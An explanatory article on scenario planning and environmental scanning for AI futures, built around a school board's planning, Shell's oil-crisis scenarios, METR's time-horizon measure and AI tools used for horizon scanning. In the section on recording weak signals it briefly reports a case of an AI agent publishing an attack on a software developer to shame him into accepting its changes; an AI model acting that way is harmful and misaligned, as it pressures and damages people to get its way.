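# Scenario planning and outside-in environmental scanning for AI futures

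## What scenario planning and outside-in scanning are

Scenario planning is a way of making decisions when the future is hard to predict. Planners write a few contrasting accounts of the future and ask how a decision would fare in each. Environmental scanning is the systematic search for changes outside an organisation that could affect it. People often call it horizon scanning when they are looking for early or distant changes. Scenario planning arranges what scanning finds into futures that a group can discuss. Armed forces, companies and governments have used both methods for decades, and in the 2020s researchers began to apply them to artificial intelligence.

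Suppose a school system's board must decide, at the end of 2026, how to plan for AI in 2030. It has to buy software and set exams for pupils whose homework AI can do. An adviser might tell the board that there is a 60% chance that most of its secondary pupils will use an AI tutor every week by September 2030. This is a forecast, a statement of what will happen by a given date or how probable it is, and the board can check it when that date comes.

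A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, usually one of a contrasting set. In one scenario for the board, AI tutors become cheap and good, parents buy them privately, universities stop trusting coursework and set their own entrance exams, and by 2030 families value school mainly for company and supervision. Another might begin with a scandal over children's data and a law that keeps AI out of classrooms, while employers still expect school-leavers to be fluent in it. Scenarios are supposed to contradict each other, whereas a contradiction between two forecasts means at least one is wrong. The board need not think either scenario likely.

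Scearce and Fulton (2004), in *What If?*, a guide for nonprofit organisations, call such stories hypotheses and say that planners usually work with three or four. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, define scenarios in much the same way, as a small set of contrasting, plausible futures, each with consequences for the organisation's surroundings. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, a history of the method at the oil company Shell, consider the clarity of a story's logic more important than what happens at the scenario's end date. As a result, nobody can mark a single scenario right or wrong as they would a forecast, so it is hard to hold the people who write scenarios to account.

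### Starting from the outside

Outside-in thinking means considering change in the wider world first, and then what it would mean for the organisation. Most planning runs the other way, starting with what the organisation controls and working outward. Scearce and Fulton picture three rings. The organisation is at the centre, which for the board means its buildings, staff and budget. The next ring is the working environment, made up of the actors the board deals with, such as parents, the teachers' union, exam boards, software suppliers and the private school down the road. The outermost ring is the contextual environment, which the board cannot control and which includes what AI systems can do, what employers want and how courts treat children's data. Scearce and Fulton concede that the boundary between the two outer rings is blurred, but they keep them separate because planners so often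 forget the outermost one.

"What would we do if enrolment fell by a tenth?" is a typical inside-out question. It changes a number that the board already tracks and holds everything else constant. A finance office ought to ask it, but it leaves out why enrolment fell, and the right response depends on the cause. If births have fallen, the board needs fewer classrooms, and the remaining families want roughly what they wanted before. If a tenth of families have left for an AI tutoring service that teaches for three hours a day, the remaining families may soon want that too, and closing classrooms does nothing about it. The question also misses changes that don't affect enrolment. For example, employers might lose faith in school certificates because they can't tell who wrote the coursework. Enrolment would stay the same, so asking about a larger or smaller fall wouldn't reveal the problem.

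Something similar happened to American schools. Scearce and Fulton wrote in 2004 that a decade earlier, few public education administrators imagined competing with charter schools, commercial operators such as Edison, and vouchers. These rivals appeared in the schools' working environment, but the changes in politics and social attitudes that allowed them were already under way in the wider environment.

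There is no limit to what planners can study in the outside world, though, and those who start there can fail to return to their organization's concerns. Shell's top managers largely ignored their planners' scenarios in the 1980s. One explanation Wilkinson and Kupers report is that the team focused on big global developments and said too little about the energy business. Its next head, Kees van der Heijden, responded by interviewing the managers at length to find out what worried them. So the board's scenarios should start with the world and end with a decision the board has to make, like whether to sign a ten-year software contract.

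### What is settled, what is open, and what nobody can put odds on

Some developments in the outer rings are predetermined elements, meaning that they are already in motion and therefore appear in every scenario of a set. The children who will be eleven in September 2030 are alive now, so apart from migration the board knows roughly how many there will be. A student who began a four-year teaching degree in autumn 2026 will reach the classroom in 2030, with whatever the degree taught about AI. AI technology also has predetermined elements. Once a developer has let the public download a model, copies stay in circulation, so pupils in 2030 will have at least what today's free models can do, whatever happens to the companies that made them.

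A critical uncertainty is a factor that matters greatly to the outcome and whose direction is unknown. *Scenario Planning Tool v2*, a worksheet adapted from Scearce and Fulton's guide, has planners rank each driving force by its importance to the question and by its uncertainty, then keep the two or three that rank high on both. The number of pupils matters a great deal to the board but is nearly settled. Which company's chatbot will lead the market in 2030 is very uncertain but hardly matters. The board's list should include whether AI comes to handle the parts of teaching that rest on judgement, such as noticing that a child has stopped trying, and whether the law will let children use AI unsupervised. The ranking depends on who is doing it, since a legislature would treat what schools may do with AI as its own decision rather than as an uncertainty.

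In 1921, the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between measurable risk and uncertainty. Under measurable risk, people know the possible outcomes and have good grounds for their probabilities. If one school boiler in a hundred bursts each year and a burst costs $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000 a year per boiler, which the school board can compare with an insurance premium. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes.

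Suppose the board could spend $10 million on an AI tutoring system that would bring $30 million in benefits if it succeeds and nothing if it doesn't. With probability p of success, the expected gain in millions is 30p − 10, so the purchase pays if p is above one third. One adviser puts p at 60%, for an expected gain of $8 million. Another puts it at 10%, for an expected loss of $7 million. Averaging the two gives 35% and an expected gain of half a million dollars, but neither adviser believes that probability. Both have also left out the case where the system works but a new law forbids it. Scenario planners usually respond by looking for a decision the board could live with in all of these futures, perhaps a one-year contract at a worse price.

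The boundary is less sharp than Knight's distinction suggests, since anyone can be pressed to give a probability for anything. These probabilities differ in how much evidence supports them. Estimates about boilers, for example, can draw on records from thousands of schools.

### From RAND and Paris to Shell

Chermack and colleagues trace scenario planning to the 1950s, when the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close military ties, began to use it. Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND, often gets the credit, but Gaston Berger, Bertrand de Jouvenel and others in France developed a form of it at about the same time. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, the American school came to assign likelihoods to outcomes, while the French school asked more about what should happen.

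Scanning has a separate, more academic origin. In 1967 Francis Aguilar of Harvard published *Scanning the Business Environment*, a study of how managers get information about the world outside their firms. He described four modes of scanning, ranging from general exposure with no purpose in mind to a formal search for a particular answer. For example, a board member who happens to read about AI tutors is using the first mode, while a board that commissions a report on them is using the last.

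Shell began two experiments in looking ahead in 1965. The more ambitious was a computer system called the Unified Planning Machinery, which projected the company's cash flow six years out. Executives shut it down in the early 1970s after finding that many of their commitments ran well past six years and that its projections within that period were often wrong. For the other experiment, Shell put Ted Newland in a small cubicle at its London headquarters and told him to think about the future. Newland and a colleague sent senior executives their first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971. Pierre Wack, who had run planning at Shell's French company, joined them to get the executives to listen. Newland and Wack dropped the probabilities used in American scenario work and the French focus on what should happen, and asked above all that a scenario be plausible. The oil crisis of 1973, which their scenarios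 had partly anticipated, made the method well known. Even so, Shell came close to closing the operation at least three times, according to Wilkinson and Kupers.

Global Business Network, a consultancy founded in the late 1980s, did much to spread scenario planning beyond Shell and turned the process into a training course. Governments also adopted it. Scearce and Fulton mention Dutch and Scottish work on economic development in the early 1990s, and describe in more detail a 1991 South African project in which activists, politicians, trade unionists and business leaders wrote four scenarios for the end of apartheid. These included one in which negotiations broke down and another in which the African National Congress took power and caused an economic crash by overspending. The group circulated the scenarios widely, and they gave people on opposing sides a common vocabulary.

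A US government report from around 2003 estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it covered followed or derived from Shell's process. Wilkinson and Kupers take this as a sign of how widely Shell's lessons apply. It also means that much of the accepted wisdom about scenarios comes from one company, in an industry whose product stayed the same for decades, so AI is a harder test of that wisdom.

### How the method reached AI

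Early AI scenarios were simple. In 2023 the economist Anton Korinek described three futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. AGI would arrive in about five years, in about twenty, or not soon enough to matter, which he called business as usual. The AI company Anthropic published three scenarios that differed in how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. The British government and the OECD have since produced fuller sets of scenarios.

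In 2024, Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, made the general case for the method. He argued that the two usual sources of prediction, AI experts and professional forecasters, could not be relied on for AI catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. AI experts disagree widely, and their answers in a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues changed with the wording of the question. Professional forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases, but there are no known past transitions to advanced AI to count.

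The forecasters' results partly support him. Katzke cites an analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, which found that the tournament's predictions narrowly beat chance. A more favourable analysis, of other AI questions, put the site's Brier score on yes-or-no questions at 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In a long tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute paired subject experts with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other topics, and rewarded them for persuading each other. After months of debate, the two groups' views on the risk from AI had not converged.

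None of this shows that scenarios do better than forecasts. If forecasters can't tell which future is coming, planners may not be able to tell which futures to include in the set, and Katzke himself points out that scenarios computed from expert forecasts are only as predictive as those forecasts. One could reply that experts who disagree about when developments will happen may still agree about how one would lead to another, and that scenarios depend more on this than on dates. That is plausible for sets built from a few factors, but less so as factors are added, because experts would have to agree on how each pair is related, and fourteen factors make 91 pairs.

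He proposes using scenarios to choose which questions to forecast, rather than to replace forecasts. A strategy that works in every scenario can be chosen without probabilities, but most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which group is more likely. For the school board, the question might be whether children will be allowed to use AI tutors unsupervised, which is narrower and easier to forecast than how AI will change education.

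### The time horizon, a measure of AI capability

Some things about AI have turned out to be easier to extrapolate than extinction risk. The best known is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The chance of success on a task of length t is roughly 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where k sets how steeply success falls and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance is one half. The time horizon measures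 how hard a task a model can complete, not how long the model can work unattended. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people.

The numbers have risen very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase every year.

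The rate of growth is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human timings behind the chart under different assumptions and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months until September 2030, it would reach tasks that take one person more than a century of working time. No test could check that projection, and a school board could conclude very little from it.

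Unlike most work, METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and produce results that a computer can usually mark. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company completed an estimated 46% of real research tasks of two to four hours in October, double the rate in March. A time horizon of a working week would suggest a far higher rate.

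## How scanning finds early signals of change

METR can chart the time horizon because its researchers decided in advance what to measure. Nobody charts most of the changes that could upset a school board's plans. If families start leaving schools for AI tutors, the earliest evidence may be an odd story in a local newspaper, some years before enrolment figures change. Scanning is an attempt to notice such stories in time. Nearly all odd stories turn out not to signal a wider change, and much of the method is about dealing with these false leads.

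*Environmental Scanning*, a guide written for American colleges in the early 1990s, defines each of Aguilar's four modes. Undirected viewing is reading widely only to stay informed. In conditioned viewing, the reader also asks whether each item matters to the organisation. Informal search means looking for particular information without much method, as when a board member rings a friend in another district to ask how pupils there use AI. Formal search uses a planned method, such as a survey of parents, to get information for a set purpose.

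A formal search is limited to the questions somebody thought to ask. Viewing can turn up other things, but most people view the same few publications, and what they learn is seldom used in planning. Choo's (2001) review of the research, *Environmental scanning as information seeking and organizational learning*, reported that managers prefer personal sources to formal ones and that businesses concentrate on their own markets. That leaves little attention for the contextual environment, where most of the change in AI comes from.

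An organised scan assigns conditioned viewing to many people, who search further when they notice something of interest. The college guide puts the minimum staffing for continuous scanning at half the working time of one professional and one support person, plus a group of volunteers. It also cites a 1991 survey of two-year colleges in which 40% of respondents did some scanning, and only about a third of those did it continuously.

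### Scope, sources and records

The cycle starts with setting the scope, which means turning a decision the organisation faces into a question with a time range. The European Medicines Agency, for example, looks for therapies, technologies and social changes likely to affect medicines in three to ten years, according to *Horizon scanning at EMA*. The school board might ask what could change what families want from a school by 2035. If it asked only about AI products for classrooms, its scanners would ignore the families who leave. If it asked about "the future of education", they could file almost anything. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* warns that the volume of warning signs can overwhelm an organisation.

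Scanners usually break the question up with a checklist. British government analysts use PESTLE (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental), according to the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking*. The college guide uses STEEP, which has no separate legal heading. A checklist makes people look at fields they would otherwise skip, so that a board of former teachers, for example, doesn't read only about teaching.

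A checklist of categories separates changes that interact. Suppose AI tutors get cheaper (technological), more parents work from home (social), and the legislature relaxes its attendance rules (legal). Each change looks minor, but together they let a child study at home, legally and cheaply, with a parent in the next room. Six scanners who each covered one category well could all miss this. The college guide tells scanners to look for interacting trends and for second- and third-order effects, but it also has planners summarise everything by sector at the end, when the connections are most likely to get lost. A board could use the categories to choose what to read and then drop them, or it could check each pair of categories for interactions, since six categories make only 15 pairs.

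To investigate the question, the team chooses sources and assigns each one to a reader. According to the college guide, diversity is the most important criterion for choosing them. The guide suggests assigning people sources they already read, finding volunteers for the rest, and putting two people on the same source if there are enough readers. *Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026) describes a looser practice at the Centre for Strategic Futures (CSF), the Singapore government's foresight unit. Its staff pick up signals from obscure newsletters, posts on X, videos on the Chinese platform Douyin, workshops and conversations with other officials. A long list of sources can still lack diversity, for example if ten newsletters all repeat the same press release.

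*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives an inside account of more mundane obstacles at the NIHR Innovation Observatory, a British centre that scans for new medical technology. Many news sites have no advanced search and no way to download results, so staff judge each item on the screen as they find it. Because they search and filter in one step, nobody records how many items the search returned, and the centre cannot work out afterwards how good the search was.

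Recording means writing a short, dated note about something the scanner has seen. *Weak signals from the future* (2025), by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, borrows a definition of a weak signal as something that has already happened, seems strange, surprising or even ridiculous to the observer, and may be a sign of a larger change. A consultant's claim that AI will replace schools doesn't count, because that hasn't happened. Forty families renting a church hall, where their children spend three hours a morning with an AI tutor and one paid adult, would count. So does a case Tse mentions, in which an AI agent published an attack on a software developer to shame him into accepting its changes to a project.

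The college guide limits a record to half a page. The record opens with the event or idea that best indicates change and includes any available figures. Scanners make a mistake when they confuse what happened with what they think it means. "Parents are losing faith in schools" is an interpretation, and a colleague who reads only that can't form a different one.

### The filter and its false alarms

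Scanning soon produces more records than there is time to discuss. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning The Right Horizons*, report that Singapore's health technology agency identified 1,703 medical technologies between 2020 and 2023. A filter reduces such a collection to a shortlist. It can fail by letting through irrelevant signals, which *Horizon Scanning for Medical Technologies* calls noise, or by losing relevant ones, which it calls silence.

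Suppose the school board's scanners collect 1,000 signals in a year, and 10 of them are important. They use a good filter, which catches 80% of the important signals and wrongly passes only 5% of the rest. The board then receives 8 important signals and about 50 unimportant ones, so only about 14% of the signals it sees matter. That share is much lower than the filter's 95% accuracy on unimportant signals might suggest, because unimportant signals outnumber important ones 99 to 1.

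In general, if a share b of all signals is important, and the filter passes a share s of the important signals and a share f of the rest, then the share of the shortlist that is important is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). The result depends heavily on b, which nobody knows. If only one signal in 1,000 were important, less than 2% of the same filter's shortlist would be important.

The board can loosen or tighten the filter. The strict and loose filters below are invented, but they show a typical pattern. A filter that catches more of the important signals nearly always lets in more unimportant ones too.

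| Filter | Important signals passed, of 10 | Others passed, of 990 | Shortlist | Share that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 50%, wrongly passes 1%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 34% |
| Middle (80%, 5%) | 8 | 50 | 58 | 14% |
| Loose (90%, 20%) | 9 | 198 | 207 | 4% |

Moving from the strict filter to the middle one adds 43 signals to the shortlist, of which three matter, or about one in 14. Moving on to the loose filter adds another 150, of which one matters. At ten minutes per signal, the board would need about 25 hours to discuss those 150. That would be worthwhile if the one important signal were the first sign that a fifth of the pupils will leave, provided the board recognised it among 198 others at the end of a long meeting.

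It helps to have a second reader apply the middle filter's standard independently to the 58 signals, which would leave about nine, six of them important. But two people from the same office aren't independent. A story that fools one will often fool the other, and they may also tend to reject the same kinds of signal. Mankelwicz and Kitahara, in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, propose but don't test the hypothesis that managers notice a weak signal more readily when it comes with numbers, and more readily still when the numbers belong to their own field. If they are right, two readers from a finance office might both overlook the church hall, because it comes with no numbers they would recognise.

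Missed signals are harder to study than false alarms because they are mixed in with everything else the filter rejected. The middle filter rejects 942 signals, two of which are important. If the board checked a random hundred of the rejected signals, it would have about a one-in-five chance of including at least one important signal, and the reviewer would still have to recognise its importance. Real scans seldom allow even this much analysis. *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* notes that horizon scanning in medicine has no standard guidance for reporting how a team identified, selected and prioritised its signals, so outsiders can't compare one team's filter with another's.

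### Clusters and Monday meetings

Clustering groups shortlisted signals that may belong to the same larger change. Some groups are obvious, as when Tse puts a pop-up bar run by the betting site Polymarket together with the popularity of games that sell random prizes, and sees gambling spreading into everyday life. Another of CSF's clusters combines home visits by fitness trainers in China with attacks by Americans on food-delivery robots. Both may reflect which services people want brought to their homes, or they may be unrelated.

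A shortlist of 58 signals contains 1,653 pairs, and a clever group can find a plausible connection in many of them. One safeguard is to ask what else should be happening if the cluster is real, and then look for it. If the church hall is part of a wider move away from full-time school, somebody should be selling daytime sports or music lessons to the same families, which a scanner can check in an afternoon.

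To interpret a signal or a cluster of signals, scanners ask what would follow if it grew. The whole CSF team, including interns, spends an hour on this every Monday. In one session, everyone brought a "weird" signal and tried to explain what made it weird. Their explanations included that it challenged an assumption or exposed a blind spot, and they concluded that weirdness depends on who is looking. In another session, they tried Marshall McLuhan's tetrad, four questions about what a new thing enhances, makes obsolete, brings back, and turns into when pushed to an extreme. When CSF teaches the tetrad to other teams, people answer alone before comparing answers, so that the first speaker doesn't settle the matter. For the church hall, the answers might be that it enhances learning at one's own pace, makes the timetable obsolete, brings back the one-room school, and at the extreme produces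 children who never have to work with anyone who disagrees with them.

The group still can't tell from this whether the signal will last. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) distinguishes noise, here meaning a random fluctuation or a detection fault, from a "blip", which is real but temporary and of little significance. Checking the facts removes some noise, but it can't rule out a blip, because a blip is real. The families did rent the hall, but their children may be back at school by Easter. Often a scanner can only look for other evidence or wait.

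### Passing a signal on, and responding in proportion

The last step is to give the interpretation to somebody who can act on it. The college guide recommends a newsletter with boxes for wild speculation. Tse describes using individual signals in research projects and presentations, and using clusters to start new projects or alert other teams. CSF also works with colleagues from outside the unit to rank clusters. When this step fails, it is usually because the recipient finds the material interesting, agrees that it's vague, and does nothing.

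The management theorist Igor Ansoff wrote the classic account of this failure, *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), after the 1973 oil crisis. He pointed out that most of the firms caught by the crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, although commentators had blamed earlier business surprises on a lack of them. He thought managers ignored vague information until it became specific enough to put into a plan, which left them little time to use it.

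Mankelwicz and Kitahara set out Ansoff's five levels of knowledge. At the lowest, a manager only senses a threat or an opportunity. Next she learns its source, then roughly how large its effects will be and when they will arrive, then what responses are available, and finally how things will turn out. Ansoff called a signal weak while the manager knows only that something is coming and perhaps its source. On this account a signal's strength depends on who receives it, so the church hall is a weak signal to the school board and a very strong one to the company that supplies the tutor.

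His remedy was to strengthen the response as the organisation learns more, from watching more closely, to becoming more flexible, to acting directly. When the board hears about the church hall, it can ask departing families why they are leaving, which takes only a few phone calls. Once it knows that cheaper tutors and looser attendance rules are causing the departures, it can avoid commitments that are hard to undo, perhaps by leasing classrooms instead of building them. It should close a school or start its own part-time programme only when it has some idea how many families will leave.

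Graduated response also limits the time lost to false alarms. If the board's first reaction to each of its 58 signals took two hours, it would waste about 100 hours a year on the 50 that don't matter. If its first reaction were to set up a task force, it would soon stop listening to its scanners. *Strategic issue management* (Ansoff, 1980) does not prescribe the approach for everyone. It describes two systems that deal with issues as they come up, one for strong signals and one for weak ones, and gives criteria for choosing between these and ordinary periodic planning.

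The concept of weak signals has lasted, although Holopainen and Toivonen say in *Weak signals* that it originally lacked an accurate definition, and writers still disagree about it. According to Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023), in *Building Hyper-Awareness*, many organisations scan for weak signals, but most then dismiss them as anomalies, mainly because they have no good way to amplify them. One way to amplify a signal is to run a small trial project. For example, the board could offer three-hour days at a single school for a term and see who applies. Choo calls this kind of scanning "enacting" and uses it in place of informal search in a revised version of Aguilar's four modes.

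Governments now use scanning on a large scale. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from single government units to international initiatives. For the same project, *Scan of scans*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI, synthesised 64 published technology scans. The key technologies the OECD identifies include advanced materials, bioengineering and quantum technologies, the last of which science ministries already knew about by 2026. A synthesis of many scans favours whatever most of them mention, so it helps governments see what they should already be preparing for but is poorly suited to finding weak signals. The OECD also reports that exercises have trouble interpreting early signals, and it calls for stronger standards.

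### AI tools as scanners

Scanning involves a lot of reading, so it is an obvious use for language models. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those who did, 69% used it to analyse or cluster trends and 60% used it for horizon scanning.

Users most often mentioned saving time (39%), followed by handling large datasets (17%) and generating ideas (12%). Most used AI for simple research tasks, which made the work about 10–15% faster. A few had built it into the whole process, with agents that collect and analyse documents automatically. The most common worry, at 30%, was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal output. Others disliked having to check answers whose sources they couldn't see, or pointed to AI's dependence on English-language,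 Western and historical material, which is a serious fault in a tool for finding what is new and local. Only 27% of the users worked in organisations with formal ethical guidelines on AI. These are the opinions of people in three professional networks about the models of mid-2025, and nobody measured their output.

Schmidt and colleagues measured how much their tool AIDOC could reduce the number of records a person has to read. AIDOC needs at least three records that a person has marked as relevant. It converts the text of every record into a list of numbers representing its meaning, moves the records most similar to the marked ones to the top, and repeats this as the person marks more. On data from 12 past scans, a reader using AIDOC could have found 95% of the relevant records while reviewing about 65% fewer records. That reduction is theoretical, because a reader in the middle of a scan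 doesn't know how many relevant records are left and so can't tell when she has reached 95%. When the researchers added a rule for deciding when to stop, the reduction fell to 20%. With 1,000 records, she would read 800 instead of about 350.

AIDOC also ranks records by their similarity to those people have already judged relevant. This works for finding more medical devices of a known type, but a signal unlike any of those records will tend to rank near the bottom, even though it may be the one the school board most needs.

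In *BackTrend*, the hardest test so far, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 25 AI research topics that were well established by 2024 and searched papers from 2019 onwards for their early precursors. A candidate had to start out rare, grow, and rise again in 2024. Human reviewers kept 66 of the 125 candidates that passed the numerical tests as reference signals. The researchers then gave seven AI systems each established topic and asked for its precursors, using only evidence from before 2024. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of reference signals it finds. The best system scored 10.1%, and no system found more than 18.5% of the signals in its first ten answers.

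The answers were usually plausible, but they strayed off the topic, were too broad or too narrow, resembled a real precursor in wording but not in substance, or left out most of the list. Some answers may have been reasonable precursors that the researchers' method had excluded, so the scores probably understate the systems' performance a little. But the test was also easier than real scanning, because the systems were given the topic that had succeeded and only had to work backwards, whereas a scanner in 2023 didn't know which topics would matter. One of the models was GPT-5.4, and OpenAI has since released stronger ones, which may well do better.

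Tse reports the same weakness in practice and suggests that AI tools underrate recent or local signals because their training data contains little about them. Sparse training data cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found that more searching for fresh evidence helped only up to a moderate amount and left most of the gap. Part of the difficulty must lie in judging which evidence matters. A small trial in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* fits this. When asked whether conjunctivitis in cattle was a weak signal for human health, Microsoft's Copilot treated it as a signal but never directly addressed whether it was weak. For now, CSF has people find the signals and is experimenting with AI to analyse them.

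## How practitioners learn to notice what they had missed

People who find a signal can still miss what it means. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025) describes a submarine captain who heard muffled explosions on shore while sailing back to port on 7 December 1941. Still thinking as if the country were at peace, he told his lieutenant commander that somebody must be blasting the new road from Pearl Harbor to Honolulu. Schoemaker and Phadnis consider it more serious when people half-consciously suppress or distort a warning because they don't want to face its implications.

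In his later work on weak signals, Ansoff described three filters that a signal must pass before an organisation acts on it. One of these, the surveillance filter, is what the organisation watches. A school board that follows AI only through the catalogues of classroom software suppliers won't hear about an AI tutor that parents buy for use at home.

The mentality filter lets through information that fits people's existing beliefs. In 2020 OpenAI published a paper showing that GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, could translate and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. Anyone who already believed that predicting text had nothing to do with understanding could read the paper and dismiss the results as a novelty.

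The power filter lets through what the people in charge will accept. If the superintendent has just persuaded the board to sign a ten-year contract for one company's AI software, she may not pass on a report that free tutors now do the job better. Often people hold information back themselves, so nobody has to block it. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe managers at a large American transport company who enthusiastically debated scenarios for electric trucks but hesitated to show them to the top executives. One engineer explained that they were trained to argue from data and that the scenarios might look like fiction.

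Losses at the three filters compound. Suppose scanners notice 80% of the important signals, managers believe half of those, and office politics blocks half of the signals they believe. Then 20% of the important signals affect a decision. Better scanning tools help only with the first filter, so even perfect scanning would raise this share to just 25%, while getting managers to believe 80% of what scanners bring them would raise it to 32%.

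### How Shell's planners saw the oil shock coming

The classic case of people coming to see what they had missed is Shell before the oil crisis. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), the fullest account, is by the man who led the work and starts with a failure. Two internal studies had already found that the oil market, which had long favoured buyers, would come to favour sellers. The planners then wrote four scenarios for top management. One continued past growth and came almost entirely from existing plans. In the other three, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take, economic growth halved, or coal and nuclear power took some of oil's market.

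The managers could find no use for the scenarios, which gave them several possible numbers for the oil market but no way to judge between them. Wack did not think the managers disliked uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploring for oil. When deciding on a well, though, they had geological theory, comparable rock formations and familiar ways to spread the risk.

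The planners considered what each producing country's government would want. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for about five years and then shrink, and in all four scenarios the number of years its oil would last fell steeply. An Iranian government that understood this would stop expanding production and seek a higher price. Saudi Arabia had more oil than it needed to sell. Under oil-company logic, it would be pumping 20 million barrels a day by 1985. In all but the low-growth scenario, that would earn more than the country could usefully spend. The surplus would sit in banks and lose value to inflation, so the oil was a better investment in the ground. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and the capacity to spend the income from pumping them fast.

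A price rise would make matters worse for buyers, because it could reduce supply rather than increase it as in most markets. A government that needs $10 million a day must sell five million barrels a day at $2 a barrel, but only one million at $10. Meanwhile, the need for imported oil was accelerating because American gas production had levelled off, there were too few nuclear plants, and Japan's demand for oil was growing by some 20% a year.

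In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top management a set of scenarios in which supply broke down around 1975, when the producers' price agreement came up for renegotiation. They also presented a second set, showing what would have to happen for Shell to carry on as before. In effect, the second set spelled out the company's ghost scenario, the unstated picture of the future behind its plans.

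One Shell scenario depended on three miracles. The first was that every oil region would yield the necessary reserves, although Shell's exploration staff gave each only a 30% chance. If those chances were independent, the probability of every region succeeding would be about 3% for three regions (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) and about 0.2% for five. The second miracle was that producers would gladly run down their reserves to suit their customers. The third was that a system with no spare capacity would never face a war, an accident or a year of unusually high demand.

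Shell's top management was impressed enough to adopt scenario planning more widely, and the next tier of managers seemed to appreciate the unusually long meetings. Yet over the following months, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that every manager works within a private model of the world, which he called a microcosm, and that a scenario changes behaviour only if it changes that model.

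In 1973 the planners therefore treated the disruption as certain and told each group of managers what it would mean for them. Exploration managers would lose most of their concessions. Refiners and shippers would be in a slow-growing business. Shell had never worried much about building too many refineries, because it took for granted that a year or two of growth in demand would fill them. Demand growing at 7% a year catches up with 10% excess capacity in about 17 months, but at 2% a year it takes almost five years. For managers who still hoped for a delay, the planners added "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early.

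### How far the scenarios changed Shell

By Wack's account, the embargo that began that October convinced the managers whom the scenarios had not. He says a new oil facility typically takes five years to bring into service, so nothing managers decided in 1973 could have given Shell different refineries that winter, though they could cancel orders and react faster than their competitors. *The man who saw the future*, a strategy+business profile of Wack, describes the early response mostly as ordinary thrift.

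According to the profile, the scenarios helped Shell go from a weak financial position in the late 1960s to being one of the industry's two leaders. Heeding warnings that it later ignored might also have saved Shell from some extremely costly investments in the 1970s and 1980s. Schoemaker and Phadnis write more bluntly that Shell ignored its first scenarios, one of which anticipated a tripling of oil prices, because a small group in London had written them without involving enough top leaders. They describe later scenarios as perhaps less brilliant but far more influential, because senior managers felt ownership of them.

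Nobody can say what Shell would have done without scenarios, and much of the testimony comes from people who worked on them. Riccardo Vecchiato's study of Shell's ventures in Russia between 1994 and 2016 supports the more modest claim that scenarios can be useful even when their stories are wrong. Shell's scenarios missed some major events in the Russian energy market, but they included the growing importance of gas, the strategic value of pipelines and a more interventionist government. According to Vecchiato, having these factors in mind helped managers notice changes and respond to them successfully.

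### Re-perceiving and how to practise it

Wack called his aim "the gentle art of reperceiving", which means seeing facts one already has as part of a different situation. In his example, heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges will bring extraordinary conditions to Rishikesh within two days and to Benares within the week. Many people downstream may hear about the rain, but only those who connect it with the river will prepare by moving their furniture upstairs.

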